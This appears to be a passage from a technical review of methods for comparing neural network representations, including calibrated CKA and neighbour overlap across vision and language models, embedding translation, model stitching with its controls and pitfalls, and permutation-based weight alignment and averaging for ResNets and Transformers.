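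Suppose a small language model's best match with a vision model has a CKA of 0.50, and the chance level is 0.20 at every layer. Its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80, or about 0.38. A larger model's best match has a CKA of 0.60 and the same chance level, but an unrelated pair of its layers has a chance level of 0.45. That pair gives the highest score after shuffling, so the calibrated score falls to (0.60 − 0.45)/0.55, or about 0.27, even though the best match has improved.

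The procedure still does what its guarantee promises, which is to limit false claims of similarity between unrelated models. The trouble comes from using calibrated maxima to compare models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between CKA and language model size in four model families:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
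| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as CKA. In Pythia, CKA grew faster and the trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibration didn't change the direction of the CKA trend in any family.

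That doesn't establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically reliable trend. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large values before scaling every vector to the same length. With scaling alone, the trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so even the result that seemed most robust can change direction.

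### Adding more possible neighbours

With only 1,024 images to choose from, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. Two models can then pick the same neighbours because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million images and captions. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours picked by the vision model DINOv2 and those picked by a language model, the three-billion-weight OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The chance that both models picked the same nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

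Their explanation is that each model finds neighbours that are closer by its own measure of similarity. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both are sensible neighbours, but they don't match.

Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it tested agreement at this coarse level. Among a million candidates, stronger language models lost their advantage when the comparison used ten neighbours but regained it with 10,000.

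Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger collection, so the two experiments measure different things. In their tests, as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median ten-neighbour overlap between pairs of vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours was a fixed share of the collection.

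This reply explains why the scores differ, but it doesn't support the claim that image and text representations converge in fine detail. Identical representations would have matching neighbours at every scale, and the comparison pairs show that such agreement is possible. In the Koepke experiment, pairs of models from the same modality kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In the Shi experiment, the trend for pairs of vision models corresponds to a fall of about 58% over the 64-fold increase in images, compared with about 4% for Pythia models that differed only in seed. Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds therefore still agree on fine distinctions, while vision and language models mostly share broad categories.

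Short captions could explain the low agreement between vision and language models, since they omit details that a vision model may use. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words. They measured agreement with representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement between vision and language models then reached only 51% to 58% of the level between vision models. With CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions in which representations vary most, it reached 83% to 92% of that level.

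When the experimenters compared only images of the same class, RSA between vision and language models rose to 77–85% of the level between vision models, so the contrast is not simply between broad categories and fine details. The ordering of all pairs was harder to match than the ordering within a class.

The upward trend may also have ended. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, many of them stronger than any model in the 2024 experiment. They fitted a line relating the original models' overlap to their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the newer models, this line predicted overlap less accurately than their average overlap did. The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks, which mainly measure text prediction and common sense. All these comparisons used DINOv2 as the vision model, so overlap might rise again with a better one.

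### Shared links without shared lengths

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on the size of their similarities, while neighbour overlap covers only close inputs and ignores how close they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two factors with a score that covers the whole collection but ignores the size of the distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of the tree's n − 1 links that two models have in common.

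After calibration, tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well its lengths d₁ and d₂ match in the two models, after putting both on a common scale:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The last two columns show how much of the unweighted score remained on average over the 204 model pairs.

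| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the setting where agreement falls to about 6%, even a 10% mismatch gets almost no credit, so the low figure doesn't mean the models disagree almost completely. The rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are connected, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

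The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If it didn't, swapping one of the input's longer links for that one would make the tree shorter while still connecting everything. In the models that Shi and colleagues examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The two scores therefore measure largely the same thing, which explains why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between them. The other links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the matches increased with model size.

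Vision and language models differ in which pairs of inputs they place closer together, as well as in how close they place them. If they ordered all distances the same way and differed only in scale, a curve that stretches distances without changing their order should turn one model's distances into the other's. In a further test, such a curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

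Global convergence remains an open question. The tests support broad agreement between vision and language models, well above chance, and in the original experiment this agreement was higher among more capable models. The tests have not shown that models approach a common set of distances, but the evidence against a global trend depends partly on how researchers calibrated the scores.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why models could agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, each representation is a sum of a few attribute vectors plus noise. A lemon is yellow, sour and a fruit in any model, but the weight of each attribute depends on the model's architecture and training. Objects that share many attributes therefore end up close together in every good model, while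 their exact distances vary.

One test of this account used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. These features were usually more alike across models than the original vectors. Representations of common words were also more similar across models than those of rare words, which makes sense if more training examples reduce the noise. The predictions of language models that differ only in seed also diverge more on rare tokens.

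### What equal outputs guarantee

As noted earlier, identical output probabilities can force two networks to have linearly related final representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for networks whose score for answer y is f(x) · g(y), where f(x) is the input's final representation and g(y) is the answer's vector. GPT-2 and many classifiers have this form. The ratio of two answers' probabilities then depends only on their own scores:

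log [p(A|x) / p(B|x)] = (g(A) − g(B)) · f(x)

If two networks give identical probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the right-hand side must be too. Suppose representations have one dimension, and g(A) − g(B) is 2 in the first network and 4 in the second. If the logarithm is 6 for some input, f(x) must be 3 in the first network and 1.5 in the second. The second network's representation is likewise half the first's for every other input.

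With M dimensions, one pair of answers fixes f(x) in only one direction. The proof therefore uses M pairs whose difference vectors point in independent directions. Placing these vectors in the columns of matrices L₁ and L₂ gives

L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x), so f₂(x) = (L₂ᵀ)⁻¹L₁ᵀf₁(x).

One invertible linear map thus turns the first network's final representation into the second's for every input. The proof requires at least one more possible answer than the representation has dimensions. GPT-2 meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 units in its last hidden layer doesn't. Its ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so equal outputs would constrain at most nine of that layer's 64 dimensions. This fits the earlier finding that separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers shared only about ten dimensions in that layer.

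The theorem doesn't imply equal distances, since a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. Shi and colleagues show that the training recipe can determine the stretching. They trained linear autoencoders, which use only linear maps to compress an input into a short vector and then reconstruct it. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs had closely matching distances, however many examples they were trained on. With weight decay, the distances matched reliably from 4,096 examples up. Networks trained from two seeds may therefore have a low CKA because of a training setting, even if they have learned the same function.

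Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs doesn't guarantee similar representations, because the divergence gives little weight to improbable answers and the proof above gives them full weight. Suppose one model gives a photograph probabilities of 99.8% for "cat", 0.15% for "dog" and 0.05% for "truck", and another swaps the last two probabilities. The divergence is only 0.0011, but the logarithm of the dog-to-truck ratio changes from 1.1 to −1.1. If both small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the divergence would be too, but these logarithms would stay the same.

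Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a stricter distance between outputs, based on the logarithms of probability ratios, and prove that a small distance does guarantee similar representations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues report that representations came closer to matching linearly with more data, larger networks and further training.

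These theorems concern networks that have the same inputs and the same set of possible answers. They don't apply to comparisons between a vision model and a language model, so they don't directly support the claim that representations converge across modalities.

### Translating embeddings without paired texts

If two models arrange texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to match their representations without knowing which vectors come from the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, do this for text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Their system, vec2vec, trains on unpaired vectors from different models. It learns to map each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into another model's vectors.

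They tested the translation method on texts from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, in batches of 8,192. In one test, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the target model's own vectors. The closest target vector belonged to the right text 99% of the time, and the right text had an average rank of 1.19. The first model's untranslated vectors gave a similarity of −0.03 and an average rank of 4,169, no better than chance.

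Optimal transport, an older method, matches two sets of points as a whole. It reached an average similarity of 0.70 but almost never found the right text, which it ranked 2,774th on average. A fairly high average similarity is therefore weak evidence of a successful translation. Dar (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations in *mini-vec2vec*.

The result shows that the embedding models arranged these texts similarly enough for a translator to find the correspondence. However, vec2vec had trained on vectors from the same dataset, and both models process text. Koepke and colleagues argue that unpaired matching has worked only in restricted settings and doesn't extend to realistic combinations of images and text. For example, one study that matched images with language used CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet. The task is harder across modalities, perhaps because neighbour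 overlap collapses in large collections, so individual images and captions share few close neighbours that could guide the match.

### Convergence and interchangeability

The vec2vec test also shows that similar representations needn't be interchangeable. One model's vectors were useless in the other's space until they were translated, although the two arrangements had enough in common for a nearly perfect match. A company that changes its embedding model therefore has to recompute or translate its stored vectors, however similar the two models are.

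Models can behave interchangeably without having similar representations. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Kumar and colleagues, in which models agreed in function but their internal representations were misaligned.

Models can agree on which items are neighbours and still answer questions differently. Pythia models that differ only in random seed kept nearly all their neighbour overlap on larger collections, but agreement between their multiple-choice answers, corrected for chance, was only about 0.5 (kappa).

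## Joining part of one network to part of another

Stitching feeds the output of one network's early layers into the late layers of another, which directly tests whether the second network can use the first's representation. Even a high similarity score isn't enough to establish this, because it only compares the two representations.

### How to make a join

Take two trained networks, f and g.

1. Cut f after layer i and keep the early part, F. For an input x, F(x) is f's representation at that layer.
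2. Cut g after layer j into an early part G and a late part H, so that g(x) = H(G(x)).
3. Replace G with F, followed by a small connecting layer T. The joined network is h(x) = H(T(F(x))).
4. Freeze the weights of F and H, and train only T.
5. Compare h's accuracy on a test set with g's.

Some researchers report the stitching penalty, which is h's error minus g's error. Others report relative accuracy, which is h's accuracy divided by g's. If g classifies 92% of images correctly and h 90%, the penalty is 2 percentage points and the relative accuracy is 97.8%.

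The connecting layer is necessary because hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose g outputs x by computing relu(x) − relu(−x), and f does the same with its two hidden units in the opposite order. Without T, g's output layer would subtract the wrong one of f's units and give −x. A T that swaps the units fixes this.

T is usually an affine map, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. It uses the same matrix and vector at every image position in a convolutional network and for every token in a Transformer. Between two layers with 64 units per position, T has only 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 weights.

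There are two main ways to fit T. Task-loss training minimises the joined network's loss on the correct labels, or sometimes on g's own outputs. Direct matching ignores the labels and makes T(F(x)) as close as possible to G(x), the representation that H normally receives:

minimise the average of ‖T(F(x)) − G(x)‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no step-by-step training.

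The experimenter also chooses where to cut, usually at the same depth in both networks, and which network supplies the early layers. Swapping f and g is a separate test and can give a different result.

### The case for interchangeable parts

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the connecting layer. For g, they used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers and an error rate of 43%. They replaced its early layers with those of three similar networks, trained on ImageNet, Places (a collection of scene photographs), or both. The table gives the joined network's error on ImageNet.

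| Cut after convolutional layer | Early layers from ImageNet | From both | From Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The error was above 99% without a trained T. With a trained T, the first two layers were almost interchangeable regardless of the networks' training data, but the fifth layer was more specific to its task.

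Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) generalised from results like these in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They contrasted two scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network has its own incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the novel's opening remark that happy families are all alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Their experiments favoured the second scenario.

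They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers from different random weights, using six architectures that included ResNet-18, a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. Joining the two networks in a pair lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, wherever the networks were cut. The result was similar when the two networks had non-overlapping training sets. Pairs like these usually have a high loss barrier between them, which means their parts can be compatible even when averaging their weights would fail.

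Changing the training objective made little more difference. In self-supervised learning, a network learns its representations from unlabelled images, and only a simple final classifier uses labels. Bansal and colleagues joined the early layers of three such networks to an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with penalties of up to 5 points. On CIFAR-10, even a network that had learned only to tell animals from objects could supply the first half of the layers for a normal ten-class network. A network trained with half its labels randomised could also do this, but not one trained with entirely random labels.

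Replacing the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000 raised its accuracy. Early layers from wider networks also improved narrower ones, but not the reverse. Bansal and colleagues concluded that with more data, width or training time, a network learns better versions of the same representations.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently reached similar conclusions. They joined pairs of networks that differed in initial weights and data order. They used a ten-layer network and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and Inception V1 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Training the join on the task loss gave nearly perfect relative accuracy at most cuts in the ResNet-20, and wider versions did better. The worst join, after the first convolutional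 layer, had a relative accuracy of 80%.

When both networks were trained on CelebA, relative accuracy was between 99.8% and 100.1% at every cut. When the early layers came from an ImageNet network, it fell from 99.8% at the earliest cut to 97.0% at the latest. Always giving the most common answer to each CelebA question would score 87.6% on the same scale, so at the latest cut the joined network kept only about three-quarters of g's advantage over that strategy.

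### What the connecting layer can do by itself

If T is powerful enough, it can learn the task instead of translating between the networks. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by letting T combine information from a wider patch of the image, up to 9 by 9 positions. This hardly changed the error, so the joins didn't depend on extra capacity. They also took F from an untrained network with random weights, and the penalty was high at late cuts but low at early ones.

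The second check supports their claim for late layers but weakens it for early ones. If random early layers work almost as well as trained ones, a successful join at those layers provides little evidence about what the two networks have learned.

Later work found that joins can succeed between layers that should not match. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) reports that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when a late layer of one fed into a much earlier layer of another. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, applied the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used for CKA. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, and joined every layer to every other, both within and between networks of the same type. The table shows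 how often each measure identified the right layer, which within a single network is the layer itself. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

| Measure | Within one ResNet-18 | Within one ViT-Ti | Between ResNet-18 seeds | Between ViT-Ti seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task-loss training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
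| Gap left by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

With task-loss training, a transformer layer usually scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. When a layer was joined to itself, T started from the direct match, which leaves the representation unchanged and is therefore a perfect solution, and training moved T away from it. Some of these failures may be near-ties, since many joins had almost the same accuracy as g. But a score that is nearly perfect for most pairs of layers can't show which layers correspond.

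Balogh and Jelasity suspected that T was producing representations unlike any that H normally receives, but which happened to lead to the right answers. To check, they trained a detector for each layer to recognise unfamiliar representations. In most cases it could separate T's output from g's own representations almost perfectly, except when early layers were joined to themselves or to their counterparts. After direct matching, by contrast, joins with high accuracy produced representations that the detector classified as normal.

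### Joining networks that use different information

Two networks can also fit together without having learned the same thing, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits so that each digit had its own colour. A network can classify these images by shape or by colour. To control which feature each network used, they trained one on images where only shape predicted the label and another on images where only colour did.

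They then joined the colour network's early layers to the shape network's late layers, and trained and tested T on images where shape and colour agreed. At all five cuts, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone, so by the usual standard the two networks were fully compatible.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues used plain coloured squares with no digits. They joined a network trained on these squares to one trained on greyscale digits, and trained T to send each colour to one of the ten digit classes. The joined network classified the squares with 100% accuracy at every cut, while the digit network scored 99% on its own task.

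The early layers weren't necessary. Smith and colleagues replaced F(x) with ten clusters of random vectors, one per class, and these also worked with a digit classifier. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, whose normal accuracy is 76%, clusters gave an accuracy below 5% at the two earliest of six cuts, 97% at the third and 100% at the last three. They also joined early layers trained on ImageNet to a network that recognises birds from pictures of their songs. Accuracy on ten ImageNet classes rose from 15% at the first cut to 88% at the last, compared with 78% for the birdsong network on its own task.

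This is possible because an affine map can send ten points in general position to any ten chosen targets, provided the space they start in has at least nine dimensions. If F puts each class in its own tight cluster, T only has to move each cluster to a place that H assigns to the right class. It doesn't matter what originally separated the clusters. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added enough noise to make the random clusters overlap, which is consistent with this explanation.

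The experiments with coloured squares, random clusters and birdsong differ from normal practice because they test T on a task that g never learned. They show what a successful join can't rule out, but they don't measure how often the result is misleading in this way for real pairs of networks. The first colour experiment is closer to normal use, since both networks could do the task they were tested on. It is also realistic because networks often learn shortcuts (rules that work on the training data for the wrong reason), and two networks with different shortcuts can fail on different unfamiliar inputs.

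### Stricter tests

Direct matching prevents T from producing useful but abnormal representations, because T is trained only to reproduce g's. Balogh and Jelasity also found that accuracy after direct matching correlated with differences in how much class information a simple probe could extract from the two representations, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets and two architectures.

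Direct matching can miss real compatibility. Least squares concentrates on the largest differences between T(F(x)) and G(x), while H may be sensitive to small ones. Csiszárik and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed at several cuts with direct matching but not with task-loss training. A poor direct match is therefore weaker evidence that the networks differ than a poor task-loss join is, although a good direct match is stronger evidence that they are similar.

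Direct matching doesn't solve the problem of different cues, however. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that it too could make networks that use different cues look similar in their deep layers. Their remedy is to test whether the networks ignore the same things:

1. For each training image x, start with random noise and adjust it until F gives it almost the same representation as x. Call the result x′.
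2. Train T on these artificial images, using g's own response to x′ as the target.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary images.

Suppose f responds only to colour and g only to shape. If x is a red 7, x′ might be a red patch with no digit. Both produce the same response in f, but g doesn't respond to the patch as a 7, so T learns the wrong translation for red 7s. If f and g ignored the same details, g would respond to x and x′ in the same way, and T would work on both.

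Athanasiadis and colleagues joined early layers from four networks to the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, g: g itself, a network trained from another seed, a self-supervised network, and a network trained on images in which the colour of one added pixel revealed the class. With ordinary stitching, all four showed high agreement with g in the deep layers. In the stricter test, agreement fell more steeply for each successive network, and for the pixel network it quickly reached chance. The stricter test therefore showed a difference even between seeds, which ordinary stitching had largely missed.

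The stricter test also changed an earlier conclusion about adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to mislead them. Ordinary stitching had suggested that these networks were similar to normal ones. The stricter test showed that the two types differ, and that adversarially trained networks are more similar to one another than the networks in any other pairing are. These experiments cover only image classifiers, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of true similarity to check the method against.

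Two representations are equivalent for a task only if good joins exist in both directions. Suppose f separates wolves from huskies, while g represents them identically. A join from f to g loses nothing, because T can merge the two groups, but no T can recover the distinction in a join from g to f. Almudévar and Ortega prove more generally that, if H makes the best possible use of its input and T can be any function, a perfect join from f to g exists exactly when F(x) contains all the information about the correct answer that G(x) does. In their experiments, the two directions often gave clearly different results.

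Two networks that can be joined successfully for a task with a few broad classes may still differ in ways that matter for a more detailed task. Almudévar and Ortega tested the same CIFAR-100 networks on the original 100 classes and on 20 broader groups, and relative accuracy was almost always at least as high for the broad groups.

Testing both directions doesn't remove the problem of different cues either. When colour and shape always agree, each cue contains all the information about the label, so a colour network and a shape network can be equivalent in this sense. Smith and colleagues found joins that beat g's accuracy in both directions at some layers. This also undermines the idea that a join must have supplied a better representation if it improves on g, since two networks can't each have a better representation than the other.

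Nearly all this evidence comes from image classifiers. The closest thing to a language-model example is the earlier experiment that combined one seed's brain-prediction adapter with another seed's final layer, but those networks were not independently trained.

### A protocol for a careful test

For two networks that differ only in seed, a careful tester could proceed as follows:

1. **Keep T simple.** Use an affine map shared across positions or tokens, and cut the networks at several depths.
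2. **Fit T both ways.** Start with direct matching and record the accuracy, then continue with task-loss training and record it again. If only the second result is good, check whether T's output looks like g's normal representations.
3. **Try several starting points before reporting a failure.** Csiszárik and colleagues found that training from a random T sometimes got stuck, while training from the direct match worked consistently well. A failed join may only mean that training didn't find a good T.
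4. **Run controls at every cut.** Join g to itself to find the best result the procedure can give, and use an untrained F to see how much T and H can do without learned early layers. Clusters of random vectors show whether class separation alone would be enough. When comparing recipes, also join two seeds of the same recipe to get a noise floor.
5. **Test both directions** and report the lower relative accuracy.
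6. **Compare individual answers as well as accuracy.**
7. **Separate the cues.** Test on images where likely shortcuts, such as background colour, no longer predict the label, or use the artificial images of invariance-aware stitching.

If a pair passes the first six steps, the tester can say that a simple map makes the two representations interchangeable for this task and these inputs. The tester can say that the networks use the same information only if the pair also passes the seventh step.

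## Aligning and averaging the weights of two networks

Unlike stitching, averaging two networks' weights uses no trained layer to translate between them, so it can work only if the weights are already aligned. Averaging the two versions of |x| works only if we first swap one network's hidden units. If reordering the units also made averaging work for large networks, much of the apparent difference between training runs would be only a difference in how the units are numbered.

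### Curved paths and the permutation conjecture

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Draxler and colleagues found that a curved or bent path of low loss often connects independently trained networks, even when the straight line between them crosses a barrier of high loss. One way to find such a path is to put a third set of weights between the two networks and train it until the loss is low along the straight segments joining it to each network.

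Spare units help to make such paths possible. With two hidden units, every path between the two versions of |x| has a barrier. Each unit's incoming weight must change sign, and when one of them reaches 0, only the other unit still responds to the input. A single relu unit outputs 0 for all positive or all negative inputs, so the loss must reach at least 1/6 (with squared error and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1). A third hidden unit, with weights of 0, removes the obstacle:

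1. Give unit 3 the same incoming weight as unit 1. Its outgoing weight is still 0, so the output doesn't change.
2. Gradually shift unit 1's outgoing weight to unit 3. The two units respond identically, so their total contribution stays the same.
3. Unit 1 is now idle. Change its incoming weight from 1 to −1, then shift unit 2's outgoing weight to it.
4. Unit 2 is now idle. Change its incoming weight from −1 to 1, then shift unit 3's outgoing weight to it.

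Units 1 and 2 have now swapped places, and the loss stayed at 0 throughout. Şimşek and colleagues showed in 2021 that adding units to larger networks can also connect solutions that differ only in the order of their units. A winding path doesn't help with averaging, though, because the average of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them.

Entezari and colleagues made a bolder proposal in 2021. They conjectured that if two networks are wide enough, there is very probably a permutation π of the second network's units that almost removes the straight-line barrier:

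B(θ₁, π(θ₂)) ≈ 0.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of this idea from a strong one. In the weak version, the permutation can depend on the pair, so a network might need one ordering to connect with a second network and another to connect with a third. The strong version requires a single ordering of each network that works with all the others.

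The theorem Entezari and colleagues proved covers much less than their conjecture. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that it applies to networks with one hidden layer at their random initial weights. For deep trained networks, the evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from experiments, which need a way to find the permutation.

### Finding the permutation

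A ResNet50 has far too many orderings to try them all. Weight matching, one of three methods that Ainsworth and colleagues proposed, looks for the ordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. With one hidden layer, it gives every possible pairing of units a score, which is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. For the two versions of |x|, the scores are:

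| | Second network, unit 1 | Second network, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First network, unit 1 | (1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 0 | (1)(1) + (1)(1) = 2 |
| First network, unit 2 | (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) = 2 | (−1)(1) + (1)(1) = 0 |

Pairing each unit with its counterpart in the other network gives a total of 4, while keeping the existing order gives 0. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. Because reordering a network's units doesn't change the overall size of its weights, the pairing with the highest total also gives the smallest distance between the two networks' weights.

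Deeper networks are harder to match. Reordering one hidden layer also rearranges the weights that lead into the next, so the scores in each layer depend on the orderings of its neighbours. If P_ℓ is the reordering of layer ℓ, the method tries to maximise the sum over all layers of

⟨W_ℓᴬ, P_ℓ W_ℓᴮ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ⟩,

where A and B are the two networks and ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. No known algorithm solves this joint problem efficiently. Weight matching therefore holds all orderings but one fixed, solves the assignment problem for that layer, and moves on to another. It repeats this until a full pass through the layers brings no improvement. The result may not be the best ordering, but the procedure needs no data.

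Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs units that respond alike. For inputs of −2 and 3, unit 1 of the first |x| network and unit 2 of the second both give 0 and 3, so activation matching pairs them. With this method, each layer is a separate assignment problem. The third method starts from weight matching and then adjusts the permutation by gradient descent to lower the loss of the mixed network.

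### Barriers and the widths they require

Ainsworth and colleagues connected large ResNets with no barrier after a search of seconds to minutes, but thin networks still had barriers. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 the method needed a VGG-16 four times as wide as usual and a ResNet-20 32 times as wide. Most weights connect two widened layers, so a network 32 times as wide has roughly a thousand times as many weights. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers between ResNet-20s of normal or double width stayed large even after weight matching. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger drop in performance than Ainsworth and colleagues did.

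Part of the drop has a simple cause. Matched units are rarely identical, and averaging two imperfectly correlated signals shrinks their variation. If two units each have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, their average has variance

(1 + 1 + 2ρ)/4 = (1 + ρ)/2.

With a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls to 0.7. If ten layers in a row each lost the same share, less than 3% of the variance would remain, and the last layers would receive almost the same signal for every input.

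*REPAIR* (2022) corrects this by rescaling each unit in the averaged network so that its activity varies about as much as in the original networks. For a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the barrier from 16% to 1.5%. For ResNet50s on ImageNet, it raised the averaged network's accuracy from below 1% to 56.5%, compared with 76% for a normal ResNet50.

The correction explains why earlier experiments disagreed. Ainsworth and colleagues used ResNets with LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input and so counteracts the shrinkage. Networks without LayerNorm seem to need the correction at practical widths. But a rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals, so the REPAIR results support a weaker claim than the conjecture.

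Kiss and colleagues found evidence of a real correspondence between matched units by looking near the ends of the line between two networks' weights instead of at the middle. They trained 50 pairs of ResNet-20s at each of several widths. At 16 times the normal width, mixing 10% of a matched partner's weights into a network raised its accuracy slightly, by 0.18 percentage points on average. Without matching, the same mixture lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the weights equally far in a random direction had almost no effect.

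Designers can also try to avoid the matching problem by making the units distinguishable before training. In one approach that Bürgin and colleagues analyse, some of each unit's incoming weights are held constant at the same values in every run, and only the others start from new random values. When this works, a unit tends to learn the same feature in every run, and the networks can be averaged without reordering their units. It doesn't always work, because units with different inputs may still compute the same features. A unit that receives nothing from one pixel can often compensate by using neighbouring pixels with similar values. But training favours small weights, so if a feature needs much larger weights at unit 7 than at unit 2, unit 2 will learn it in most runs.

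### The extra symmetries of Transformers

Reordering hidden units isn't enough to align two Transformers, which have other symmetries. A Transformer keeps a vector for each token or image patch, and each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer, carry information from one token's vector to another's.

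Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, take three more symmetries into account:

- **The order of the heads.** A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference.
- **Invertible maps inside a head.** A head's attention scores depend on two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M, and W_K by the transpose of M's inverse, leaves that product unchanged. With single numbers in place of matrices, 2 × 3 and 4 × 1.5 both give 6. Another pair of matrices, which determines what the head passes on, has the same freedom.
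- **Rotations of the residual stream.** Before a layer uses a token's vector, a step called RMSNorm divides the vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't affect. If all layers write their results in rotated form and undo the rotation when they read, the function stays the same. Many Transformers use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the vector's average, but neighbouring weights can absorb that step.

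Reordering the residual stream's dimensions is a special case of rotating it (here including reflection), so a search that only tries reorderings misses nearly all possible alignments.

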